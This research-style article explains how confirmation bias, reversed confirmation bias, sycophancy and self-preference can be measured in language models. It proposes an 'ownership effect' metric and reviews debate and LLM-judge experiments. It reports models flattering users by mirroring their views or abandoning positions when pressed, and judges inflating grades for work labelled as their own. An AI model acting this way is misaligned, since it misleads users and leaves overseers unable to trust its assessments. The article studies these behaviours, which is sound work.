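# Confirmation bias and reversed confirmation bias in language models trained to criticise

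## What confirmation bias means in people and in language models

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s, and researchers now look for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This matters because developers use models to check answers, including answers the same models wrote, and train some of them to find faults. A model that is too lenient with its own answers is a poor checker. Training it to find faults might correct this bias, or might reverse it, so that the model judges an answer more harshly because it wrote that answer.

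Suppose someone asks a model whether a town should replace the traffic lights at its busiest junction with a roundabout, and the model says yes. The person then asks for the best case for the roundabout and, separately, the best case against it. Traffic engineers who do not know the model's answer grade both essays, and they give the case for the roundabout a clearly higher grade.

That result would fit confirmation bias, but it would also fit several more ordinary explanations. The roundabout may be the better choice, in which case any competent writer would produce a stronger essay in its favour. The model's training text may have contained more good writing on that side, or the engineers may prefer roundabouts. If the case against had come out ahead, the same doubts would apply, and it would also be possible that a model with a lot of practice at finding faults writes strong objections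 to any proposal, whether or not the proposal was its own.

### One-sided reasoning in people

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review that much of the work on language models cites, Nickerson (1998) distinguishes building a case on purpose, as a lawyer does for a client, from being one-sided without intending to. Psychologists mostly use the term "confirmation bias" for the second kind, which the reasoner may not notice. A model told to write the best case for or against a roundabout is building a case on purpose, so the one-sidedness of either essay is not a sign of bias. It could be a sign of bias if the model argues one side better than the other.

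People show confirmation bias partly in how they search for evidence. In Wason's number task, they guess the rule behind a triple such as 2-4-6 and mostly test triples that fit their guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted this task for eleven language models. People also show the bias in how they weigh evidence. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same video of a child taking a school test. Viewers placed her work above her grade level if they thought her family was well-off, and below it if they thought her family was poor.

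How much discounting of unwelcome evidence is too much? Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, put the weighing into a formula. Let $b$ be a person's confidence in a claim. Let $x$ be the probability that a given argument holds if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it holds if the claim is true, so that an $x$ above 1 counts against the claim. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives a new confidence of $b/(b + x(1-b))$. The biased reasoner in their model swaps $x$ for a distorted value:

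$$x' = 2x \cdot \frac{(1-b)^{\gamma}}{b^{\gamma} + (1-b)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly prior confidence distorts a person's reading of the argument. Under Bayes' rule, someone who is 80% confident and meets an argument with $x = 2$ would drop to 67%. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the argument's perceived force shrinks from 2 to 1.33, and confidence falls only to 75%. At $b = 0.5$ there is no distortion, which matches experiments where people with no view on a topic tend to show no bias.

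Baccini and Hartmann go on to show that stopping at 75% can be perfectly rational. If the claim fits well with everything else the person knows, that fit is itself evidence for the claim, and someone who counts it alongside the new argument can end up exactly where the "biased" reasoner does. Any definition of the bias therefore needs a clause about going beyond what the evidence warrants. A model with good grounds for its answer ought to be hard to move. (There is also a dispute about whether people weigh other people's arguments this way at all. Mercier and Sperber argue that people do accept good arguments against their own view, and Baccini and Hartmann leave the matter open.)

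The roundabout case comes closest to research on the arguments people produce themselves, where the bias is usually called myside bias. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports experiments on it from the 1980s. Twenty high-school students gave a snap judgment on a contested social issue, then had fifteen minutes to list their thoughts. They were told to show good thinking, not to persuade anyone. On average they wrote 3.45 arguments for their own side and 0.73 for the other. When an interviewer pressed them with generic prompts that gave no help with the particular issue, they produced 4.9 more arguments for the other side, a gain of 700%, so they had been able to argue against their own side all along. Only three of the twenty changed position. Students who scored higher on a short intelligence test initially gave more arguments for their own side, but no more for the other.

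So the same student could look heavily biased or fairly balanced, depending on whether anyone had asked for arguments on the other side. We should therefore be careful when comparing an experiment that lets a model choose which arguments to give with one that requires arguments for both sides.

Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, doubt that counting arguments is the right way to measure bias in a persuasive essay, because its writer is supposed to have more and better things to say for one side. They count an essay as biased only if it leaves out the other side altogether. In their first experiment, 86 psychology students wrote about a proposal to make everyone at their university take two years of mathematics. Only two students liked the proposal, but Wolfe and Britt assigned about half of the group to argue for it. The other side was ignored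 in 43% of the essays in favour and 36% of the essays opposed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students therefore neglected opposing arguments about equally often whether or not they believed what they were writing.

Essays against the requirement, the side nearly everyone agreed with, did score somewhat higher (42.2 points on average, compared with 40.7) and run longer. This is the roundabout result with human writers, and it has the same flaw. Maybe the students wrote better because they agreed with their essays, or maybe the case against compulsory calculus is easier to make. Telling these explanations apart would require a second group of students who wanted the requirement, and there were almost none.

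### What counts as a model's own answer

An experimenter who asks a person for an opinion can assume that the person believes it. That assumption is less safe with a model, but researchers can compare the arguments for and against a model's answer without it. They can define the model's own answer as either the answer it gave or the position it takes consistently when asked several times in different words. Both definitions rely only on output, so they leave open whether the model has anything like conviction.

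*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) treats a model's previous answer as its prior belief. The test gives the model one new fact at a time and asks after each whether a conclusion still follows. This method is simple and suits a conversation in which the earlier answer is still visible, but the model may have been almost as likely to give a different answer. If it would endorse the roundabout in six conversations out of ten, an argument against the roundabout also supports the answer it would give in the other four.

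Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, wanted a more stable measure of a model's stance. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models, ran each question five times, and took the most frequent reply as the model's stance. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model's stance changed, which left only 145. They call even this method relatively weak. It also selects questions on which the models' positions are unusually firm, so the results may not carry over to less firm answers.

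A third approach is to tell the model that it has already made a decision. In the confirmation-bias test of *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a model reads arguments against a proposal that the prompt describes as the model's own. One version of the prompt says the model has not yet made up its mind, and the other says it has already decided. The test measures how the number of opposing arguments the model calls relevant changes between the two versions. This varies the model's commitment while keeping the arguments the same. But because the decision comes from the prompt, a model could pass or fail by playing the role of a committed decision-maker, so the result may not predict how it treats an answer it reached itself.

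### Two kinds of training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to shape how it behaves. The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the outputs they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) stresses that the method relies on people's ability to notice and correct errors. People who miss an error may reward it, and they may also reward agreement. *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark of how well models resist pressure from users, cites an analysis of roughly 15,000 comparisons by Sharma and colleagues, in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%. RLHF doesn't directly reward a model for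 standing by an earlier answer, but it could do so indirectly if people prefer confident and consistent replies.

Critique training is any training that rewards a model for pointing out flaws in an answer. The model reads an answer, writes a criticism, and earns a reward if a grader approves. The grader may be a person, a program given the locations of the errors, or a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares texts. A good critic can show people errors they would have missed, which is part of the appeal. What the model learns depends on the details of the reward, especially whether it penalises invented faults, and probably also on whose answers the model practises on. A model that mostly criticises its own error-ridden drafts might come to associate its own writing with errors.

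### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Confirmation bias in a model means favouring its own answer more than the evidence warrants when it seeks, writes or weighs evidence. DERELAB supplies an example. Its puzzles concern made-up words such as "Kitylu", so a model has no outside knowledge that could justify dismissing a new fact, and a program works out the correct answer at every turn. Sadhu and colleagues compared turns on which a new fact supported the model's previous "yes" with turns on which it defeated it. Accuracy differed significantly between the two in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, and was nearly always higher when the fact supported the "yes". On one of the two reasoning types, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, answered correctly on 3.5% of the turns that called for abandoning a "yes". However, a model that simply tended to say "yes" would show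 the same gap, and the comparison has no matching set of turns on which the model had said "no" and a new fact should have changed that answer.

Sycophancy is favouring what the user appears to believe, whatever the model's own answer was. A model is being sycophantic if it recommends the roundabout to everyone else but opposes it when a user starts by calling roundabouts a waste of money. If the user had instead mentioned that a tram line crosses the junction, the same change of answer might be sensible. *BASIL* (2025) raises this problem for tests that only count how often a model switches its answer, since the user's message may contain real evidence. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes mirroring a user's viewpoint from flattering the user's self-image, and only the mirroring is likely to be mistaken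 for confirmation bias.

Sycophancy and confirmation bias favour the same answer when the user agrees with the model, so researchers can tell them apart only when the user disagrees and the two conflict. Carro and colleagues made use of this by letting each model choose which side to defend before a judge whose described personality clashed with the model's stance. The models frequently chose the judge's presumed side, but they rarely abandoned their own when given no such description.

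However, published work does not keep the two names separate. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, use "input confirmation bias" to mean that a model goes along with the slant of a question. If a user asks which health risks science has proven for MSG, a flavour enhancer, the model is likely to dwell on alleged harms and neglect the scientific consensus that MSG is safe. The definition does not refer to the answer the model would have given to a neutral question.

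Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) state in *Confirming Our Biases?* that they use the term to refer "not to models holding beliefs". They had six models answer yes-or-no questions on ten topics after the user had stated a view. A model that ignored the user's view would agree with it half the time. The models agreed 43% to 57% of the time, depending on the topic, so stating a view alone had little effect. When the prompt also asked the model to focus on reasons supporting the user's view, or on reasons challenging it, the answers went in the requested direction 63% to 84% of the time. Both results concern the user's influence, not the model's attachment to its own answer. The larger effect is still a reason for caution with the roundabout test, because asking a model to argue one side may also change its verdict.

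Other papers use the terms differently. *CogBias* (2026) puts a model's selective attention to evidence for its first output in the same category as agreement with the user. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) coins "self-sycophancy" for cases where a model playing a political partisan follows its stereotype of that partisan instead of the information it was given. That stereotype is neither the user's opinion nor, in the sense above, the model's own answer. Baccini and Hartmann would use "confirmation bias" only for hypothesis testing and "myside bias" for everything to do with arguments. Readers who see "confirmation bias" in a title therefore have to check whose belief the experiment varied.

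Over-criticism is finding faults that are not there, whoever wrote the answer. These false alarms are criticisms that call a correct answer wrong or describe a flaw that does not exist. For example, a model asked to check the town's cost estimate for the roundabout might report a mistake in the total when the arithmetic is correct. An over-critical model would do this whether the estimate came from the town's engineers, another model or itself.

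Reversed confirmation bias is treating an answer more harshly because it is one's own. A model shows this bias if it objects more strongly to an estimate presented as its own earlier work than to the same estimate presented as a consultant's. Someone who saw only the review of its own work could easily think the model was over-critical, or admirably self-critical. Nickerson's account suggests that people would rarely show this bias. He grants that people sometimes set out to disprove a hypothesis, but notes that in such cases the hypothesis is somebody else's.

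## How to measure whether a model argues harder for or against its own answer

To detect bias, the experimenter has to have graders score one essay for the roundabout and one against it. The experimenter also has to check that the model favours the roundabout, hide this from the graders, and measure how well the model argues about the same proposal when it comes from someone else.

### Collecting the arguments

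The experimenter first asks the model the question repeatedly, in different words and in a fresh conversation each time, and drops the question if the answer changes. Carro and colleagues screened their questions in a similar way and also calculated the entropy of the repeated replies, which measures how spread out they are. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 when five replies all agree and 0.97 bits when they split three to two. An experimenter who calculated entropy for every question could keep those with inconsistent answers and check whether any bias grows as answers become more consistent.

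A model that gives the same answer when a question is reworded may still change it in an argument. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared what models said when a user asked for their opinion with what they said when the user argued a side. Most models were sycophantic in 26% to 53% of cases under direct questioning, and far more often in a debate. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro took definite positions when asked but dropped them when the user argued, while Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 mostly kept theirs. An instruction to argue against the roundabout might also make a model change its answer, so it makes sense to ask for the answer again after the essays.

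The model then writes the best case for its answer and the best case against it, in separate conversations so that neither essay is a reply to the other. Both essays get the same word limit (Carro and colleagues used about 200 words per turn), but the experimenter must still check that their lengths are roughly equal, because an essay can fall short of the limit. Before grading, the experimenter removes phrases such as "as I said earlier" that would reveal to the judge which side the model had taken.

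### Scoring them

The simplest score is the number of arguments, which Perkins reported for his students. It gives a decisive objection and a quibble the same weight. When both essays have the same length, it also mostly measures how briefly the model makes each point.

An early test of language models relied on counting too, though it counted the arguments a model accepted, not the ones it wrote. This was the confirmation-bias questionnaire by Malberg and colleagues in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. If $a_1$ is the number of opposing arguments that the model calls relevant before its supposed decision and $a_2$ the number afterwards, the bias score is

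$$\frac{a_1 - a_2}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

A model that accepts six arguments before deciding and three afterwards scores 0.5. A model that goes from two to one gets the same score, though this is much weaker evidence. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, averaged 0.00 over the test's roughly one thousand cases. That could mean its count never changed, or that increases and decreases cancelled out. The models date from 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

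A less noticed item in the same questionnaire, on "escalation of commitment", is closer to what is needed here. It describes a past decision, presents evidence that the decision was a mistake, and asks how willing the model is to change it. The decision is the same in both versions of the item, but one attributes it to the model and the other to somebody else. GPT-4o scored 0.12, a slight reluctance to give up decisions that the prompt attributed to it. However, the item doesn't ask for any arguments.

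In most recent work, a human or model judges quality. The judge can grade each essay separately or pick the better of two. Comparing two essays spares the judge from having to keep a consistent scale across hundreds of them. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used this format to test whether 12 open-weight models could reproduce human rankings of arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. A serious weakness of the format is that the order of the texts can affect the choice. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models asked to choose the more persuasive of two messages tended to choose the second. Paraphrasing the messages several times did not help, and the researchers switched to grading each message separately.

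Another approach is to measure how far an essay changes the judge's mind. The judge says how likely it is that the roundabout is the right choice, reads the essay, and answers again. This measures persuasion, which may be what matters if people will act on the arguments, but a persuasive essay is not necessarily a good one. The judge's starting estimate also limits the possible change, since a judge who starts at 90% can rise by only 10 points but fall by 90. The choice between measuring persuasion and measuring quality can also reverse the result, as Carro and colleagues found.

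When judges have compared many pairs of essays, the experimenter can turn the wins into ratings. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each essay $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and sets the probability that it beats essay $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. Equal strengths give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.1 gives about 75%. Chess Elo ratings use the same model on a different scale.

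Wins reflect the quality of a model's answers as well as its bias, so wins alone can make a less biased model look more biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had a panel of models rank one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the rest of the panel did. Claude Opus, whose answers the other judges also ranked first, placed its own above 99.4% of competitors but inflated its own scores by only 0.02. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores the second most, yet placed its own answer ahead only 30.2% of the time, because the answer was usually too weak to win even with an inflated score.

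### The support gap and the ownership effect

Whatever the score, call the strength of the essay for an answer minus the strength of the essay against it the support gap:

$$G = \text{strength for} - \text{strength against}$$

A negative $G$ means that the model argued better against the answer than for it. It is tempting to stop there and conclude that a model with a negative $G$ for its own answers is biased against them. But the answer may be hard to defend, or the model may be good at finding fault with everything. To rule this out, the experimenter measures $G$ again for the same answer when it comes from another source. The difference is the ownership effect:

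$$B = G(\text{own}) - G(\text{other})$$

Suppose that two invented models, X and Y, both favour the roundabout, and a judge grades their essays out of ten.

| Model | Own answer: for | Own answer: against | $G$(own) | Same answer, other source: for | Same answer, other source: against | $G$(other) | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 8 | −1 | 6 | 9 | −3 | +2 |
| Y | 7 | 8 | −1 | 6 | 5 | +1 | −2 |

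Both models argue harder against their own answer than for it, and by the same margin. But Model X argues even harder against the roundabout when a consultant proposes it. It therefore argues less strongly against its own answers than against other people's, which is ordinary confirmation bias. Someone who saw only the first two grades could easily have concluded that Model X had reversed bias. Model Y does have reversed bias, because its objections are much stronger when the answer is its own.

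$B$ doesn't show which essay is responsible, so reporting its parts as well is useful. Both models' defences of the roundabout score one point higher when it is their own answer, but their objections score one point lower in X and three points higher in Y. The change in objections is probably the more informative number for finding out what training on criticism does.

The subtraction removes factors that affect both gaps equally. If $a$ is how much easier the answer is to defend than to attack, $h$ is the model's general skill at raising objections, and $w$ is the effect of ownership, then $G(\text{own}) = a - h + w$ and $G(\text{other}) = a - h$, so $B = w$. A judge's liking for roundabouts adds to $a$, so it cancels too. This assumes that the effects add up, which fails near the ends of a scale. If a model's objections earn ten out of ten in both conditions, ownership can't raise their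 score. Bradley–Terry strengths avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. With them, $G$ is the log-odds that the essay for the answer beats the essay against it. If that essay wins 40% of the time when the answer is the model's own and 25% when it is the consultant's, the gaps are −0.41 and −1.10, and $B$ is +0.69.

Subtracting makes $B$ noisier than a single grade, because $B$ combines the grades of four essays. If each grade varies randomly by about one point, independently of the others, $B$ for a single question varies by about two. Averaging over 100 questions reduces the standard error to 0.2, which is easily enough to detect effects as large as those of X and Y, but an effect of 0.4 would be borderline.

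### When the other source gives a different answer

When a researcher compares how a model treats its own answers with how it treats other models' answers, $a$ no longer cancels. A capable model is right more often than not, and true answers are easier to defend, so the model will look biased in its own favour even if authorship has no effect on how it argues.

The obvious remedy is to compare only answers that are equally correct. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show how much difference this makes in a related task, where a model judges answers instead of arguing about them. Earlier researchers had looked at questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and had counted a vote for its own answer as bias. But a model that got a question wrong is also likely to be unsure which answer is right, and some of those votes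 may be guesses. So Roytburg and colleagues swapped the judge's answer for another model's answer that had also lost to the rival, and asked the judge to choose again. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the losing answer, their measure is

$$\Delta s = s(\text{own losing answer}) - s(\text{another model's losing answer})$$

This is close to an ownership effect, but with one vote instead of a pair of essays. When they applied it to reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. Llama 4 Scout's apparent bias on a reading-comprehension test fell from 35.3% to 6.5%. Gemma 2 9B's fell less on a set of open-ended requests, from 43.5% to 22.9%.

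Some of the corrected values are negative. Llama 3.1 8B went from 33.5% to −7.6% on the reading test, so it was less likely to vote for its own losing answers than for other models' losing answers. Roytburg and colleagues were looking for self-preference, so they tested only whether the effect was above zero. That test gave a p-value of 1.000, but a test for a negative effect on the same 2,341 examples would have been highly significant. This may be reversed bias that the one-sided test missed. The other models' losing answers may also have been less bad, because the matching required only that both answers lose, not that they lose by the same amount. Studies of reversed bias should use a two-sided test and match answers more closely.

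### What judges get wrong

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most experiments use model judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that replacing the judge can change the scores of the same texts. The same judge should therefore score all the essays in an experiment.

That judge will favour some answers before it reads the essays. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the judge picked the same side of a question in roughly 78% to 86% of repeated trials, whoever was arguing. This steady preference cancels in $B$ when the answer is the same in both conditions, but it leaves few close decisions for the essays to influence. Choosing questions so that the model's own answer is "yes" about as often as "no" gives some further protection against the judge's preferences.

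The order of two responses also affects a judge's verdict. When Yang and colleagues swapped the responses, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges they tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, and the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32%. The standard precaution is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. Taking several votes from the same judge helps much less, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on one test from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

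Length and tone are harder to neutralise, because longer arguments are sometimes better. Yang and colleagues added meaningless padding to responses and found that its effect on verdicts was 0.547 in the weakest judge and about 0.13 in the MiniMax models. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested padding on five small open-weight judges that were comparing summaries. With a plain prompt, padding shifted verdicts towards the padded summary by 4–11 percentage points. Telling the judge to work through a list of criteria increased the shift to 9–14 points, while having it write down its evidence, with quotations, before giving any score cut the shift to 2 points or less. A more confident tone had similar effects. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and their judges were far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

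Asking a judge to reason more carefully doesn't always help. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), examples and step-by-step reasoning made judges perform more evenly across short and long arguments. But those judges had been doing worse on long arguments, not rewarding padding, so the result doesn't really conflict with cases where careful reasoning didn't help. An experimenter has to test the particular judge and prompt, for example by padding some essays on purpose.

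Judges can also defer to hints. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) had two judges inspect the same completed database task, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. One judge had also seen a false note from a supposed expert saying that the work had failed. Despite its own check, that judge marked the work as a failure and scored it 0.70, while the other scored it 0.99. A note saying which essay matches the writer's opinion could plausibly bias a judge in a similar way, which is a good reason to hide authorship from the judge completely.

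Errors that remain can be corrected if their rates are known. Suppose that the judge, instead of grading whole essays, marks each objection as sound or unsound. Let $q_1$ be the probability that it accepts a sound objection and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects an unsound one. If $\hat p$ is the share of objections that the judge accepts, the corrected share is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

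The formula comes from medical testing, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to model judges. In the paper's running example, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad items and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. It therefore overstates the share of good items when the true share is below 75%, and understates it when the true share is above 75%.

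The judge's errors do fairly little harm to the measured ownership effect if its error rates are the same in both conditions. Suppose 80% of a model's objections are sound when an answer is presented as its own, and 60% when the same answer is presented as someone else's. This judge would report 78% and 66%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 12 but keeps its sign, and dividing by $q_0 + q_1 - 1 = 0.6$ restores it. Error rates that differ between the conditions are a bigger problem. For example, if the judge accepts more unsound objections when they are politely worded, and the model is politer about other people's answers, the judge could report an ownership effect where none exists.

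To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of the items it has marked. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled items are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. It would be wise to label a sample from each condition. The method treats the human labels as the truth, which is reasonable for arithmetic but much less so for a question like whether roundabouts are a good idea.

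### Swapping the label or hiding the answer

The prompt has to tell the model whose answer it is writing about, because the test measures how that information affects its essays, but the judge should never know. The cleanest way to do this is to keep the answer word for word the same and change only who is said to have given it. One prompt says "you recommended a roundabout", another says that a consultant did, and each time the model writes one essay for the answer and one against it. Because the answer is the same, it is equally true and equally easy to defend under both prompts.

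*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how labels can affect grading. Chae and colleagues had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, thirty times over, and then grade all the selections on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no story text, so no judge could recognise its own prose. Without labels, seven of the ten graded their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also graded Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. The average preference for a judge's own selections dropped to 0.003 points.

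They next took pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had graded about equally, and presented each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, and who had actually made them had no detectable effect. So the models favoured work they took to be their own, but showed no such preference when they weren't told whose it was.

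The grades without labels also serve as a baseline. GPT-5.5 gave selections labelled as its own about the same grade as unlabelled ones, but marked down those labelled as another model's by 0.34. Claude Opus 4.7 marked up selections labelled as its own by 0.28 and left the others almost unchanged. Both models have a positive ownership effect in this grading task, but only Opus was more lenient towards work labelled as its own. An argument-writing experiment could likewise separate leniency towards a model's own answers from harshness towards another's by adding a third prompt that presents the answer without naming a source.

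In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall grades by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility grades by 0.12. The drop is small, but it suggests that a model could grade its own work more generously on one criterion and more harshly on another, which a single overall grade would not show.

Label swapping leaves several things uncontrolled, including that a model may recognise its own writing whatever the label says. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to guess which outputs were theirs and measured self-preference as a ratio, with values above 1 indicating bias. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised and lower for its other outputs. Short answers such as "build the roundabout" contain few clues to who wrote them, but a page of reasoning might contain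 enough for a model to recognise it as its own.

The choice of the other source also matters. A model may reasonably be gentler with a consultant's answer because a consultant has expertise. Chae and colleagues avoided brand names for this reason, citing an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores from all the judges and "Gemini" lowered them. "Another language model" is more neutral, but the model may still guess how good that other model is.

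Changing the label on an answer doesn't change the model's opinion of it. A model that favours the roundabout will still favour it after being told that a consultant proposed it. The label swap therefore detects whether a model treats an answer differently because of who gave it, but it can miss a bias towards any position the model agrees with. Detecting that bias requires a second model that opposes the roundabout, so that each side of the question is one model's own view and the other model's opposing view. Wolfe and Britt lacked this comparison group because nearly all their students disliked compulsory mathematics. The two models may differ in skill, but general writing ability cancels within each model's support gap. A particular talent for objections cancels only if the questions are balanced so that each model says "yes" equally often.

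Hiding the earlier answer, instead of relabelling it, isolates the effect of seeing that answer. It has the same limitation as relabelling, since the model would probably reach the same answer again. It may also remove useful reasoning that accompanied the answer, so a change in the essays could reflect missing information instead of a weaker commitment to the answer.

### Attributing the effect to training

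Finding a negative $B$ in a model that has had critique training would not show that the training caused it. Commercial models differ in size, data and many stages of training, and comparing two of them can't isolate one ingredient. The experimenter needs copies of a single checkpoint, a saved state of a model partway through its development. One copy gets rewards for finding flaws. A control copy gets the same amount of further training on the same questions and answers, but with rewards for something else, such as solving the questions correctly. The effect of the critique rewards is then

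$$D = B(\text{critique-trained copy}) - B(\text{control copy})$$

Training has reversed the bias only if the control copy's $B$ is zero or above and the critique-trained copy's is below zero. A negative $D$ isn't enough to show this. If the control copy has a $B$ of +2 and the critique-trained copy has +0.5, $D$ is negative, but the rewards have only removed most of an ordinary confirmation bias, which would be good news. Critique training will probably also make all objections stronger, but that lowers both support gaps without changing $B$, at least until the objections reach the top of the scale.

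Training may also change the answers. If the critique-trained copy becomes more accurate, its answers will be easier to defend, and the two copies will be arguing about different answers. Comparing the copies only on questions where both give the same stable answer solves this, although those questions may be unusually easy.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traced 32 cognitive biases by finetuning the same pretrained models several times with different random seeds, and by swapping the finetuning data between models that had different patterns of bias. Changing only the seed affected the results somewhat, and slightly more for biases than for abilities such as factual knowledge. A single pair of copies could therefore differ by chance. With 100 questions and the noise assumed earlier, $D$ would have a standard error of about 0.28 from the essays alone. Adding questions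 would reduce that error but not the variation between seeds. Accounting for the variation between seeds requires several training runs of each kind.

A third copy would help to explain a negative result. One copy would practise only on its own drafts and another only on drafts by other models, with the same share of errors in both sets. If only the first copy showed the reversal, that would suggest it had learned to associate its own work with mistakes. No published experiment appears to have compared matched copies in this way and measured how they argue about their own answers.

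## What happens when models argue for and against positions they hold

The published experiment closest to the roundabout test uses ordinary commercial models, not matched copies. Carro and colleagues identified the stances that four models took consistently, then had each model argue for and against them. The models won more often when they defended their own view. But when another judge compared the arguments for quality, it preferred those written against the model's own view.

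### Winning with one side and writing better for the other

None of the questions had an official right answer. The original set of 300 had 200 questions about everyday moral choices, 50 moral dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and 50 contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Some of the 145 that remained after screening are still easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or whether a personal trainer should claim certificates he doesn't have.

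The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each debate, two of them took opposite sides and spoke three times each, and then Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, decided which stance was right. In one format, both debaters wrote each turn without seeing what the other was writing. Every pair debated every question twice, swapping sides the second time, and Haiku read each debate in both orders. In a sequential format, the second speaker could reply to the first speaker's latest turn. This was a large advantage, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won far more than half of the 290 debates.

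Carro and colleagues also ran consultancies, in which a model argues for one side without an opponent and the judge questions it before deciding.

Carro and colleagues turned the debate results into Elo ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In the simultaneous format, o3 had the highest overall rating, at +110.7, and Gemini the lowest, at −88.3. The researchers then treated each model as two players, one defending its own view and one opposing it. All four models had a higher rating when they defended their own view. They also won more consultancies that way, whether they had picked the side or the experimenters had assigned it.

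GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model from 2025, compared the quality of arguments in pairs. In each pair, one model had argued both for and against its own view on a question, and GPT-5-chat wasn't told which argument was which. It picked the clearer argument, the one that did more for a reader's understanding of the topic, the one with better evidence, and the one that was less attacking. On the first three criteria, it more often chose the argument against the writing model's own view, with p-values below 0.0001. The preference could still be small, because with 1,740 comparisons (three pairs for each model and question), a split of about 55 to 45 would be enough to produce such a p-value.

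These models' support gap is positive when measured by wins and negative when measured by GPT-5-chat's judgments of quality. Neither result shows an ownership effect, because no model argued about the same stance after reading that it was someone else's.

### Did the judge's opinions decide the debates?

Haiku was supposed to be neutral, but it had to finish by stating which stance was right. A model that thinks judges shouldn't take bribes will tend to say so, no matter how well someone argues that they should.

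Its verdicts were certainly steady, with the same side winning in roughly 78% to 86% of repeats. (That is a little less impressive than it looks. The measure counts whichever side Haiku chose more often, so even a judge that tossed a coin would score about 58% to 64%.)

A preference this strong could produce the whole result, even if the debater argued equally well for both sides. Suppose the debater's own view matched Haiku's preferred side on 80% of the questions, an invented but plausible figure. If Haiku chose its preferred side 84.5% of the time (its average in the simultaneous debates) regardless of the arguments, the debater would win 71% of debates when defending its own view and 29% when opposing it.

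The steadiness might instead come from the arguments, if one side of each question has better ones available. But this wouldn't be confirmation bias either, since the case against bribery, for example, is easier to make whoever makes it. Having the two debaters swap sides made the contest fair to them, but it didn't make the sides equally easy to defend. The four models also seem to have agreed on most questions, as they consistently gave priority to the same moral rules. There may therefore have been few questions on which two models held opposing views. Comparing the models on such questions could have separated the effect of holding a view from the effect of that view being easier to defend.

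Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, also tested Haiku as a judge. They took contested questions from ten datasets and had five models write up to 100 words in favour of each side. Another instance of the same model judged the two answers. When Haiku scored the answers separately on a set of questions about cultural norms, it gave both sides the same score 83% of the time. When it compared them directly, it called a tie only 3% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. So Haiku usually picks a winner even when it would score both sides equally. Its opinion on the question may well decide which side wins, though a coarse scale can also hide small differences in quality.

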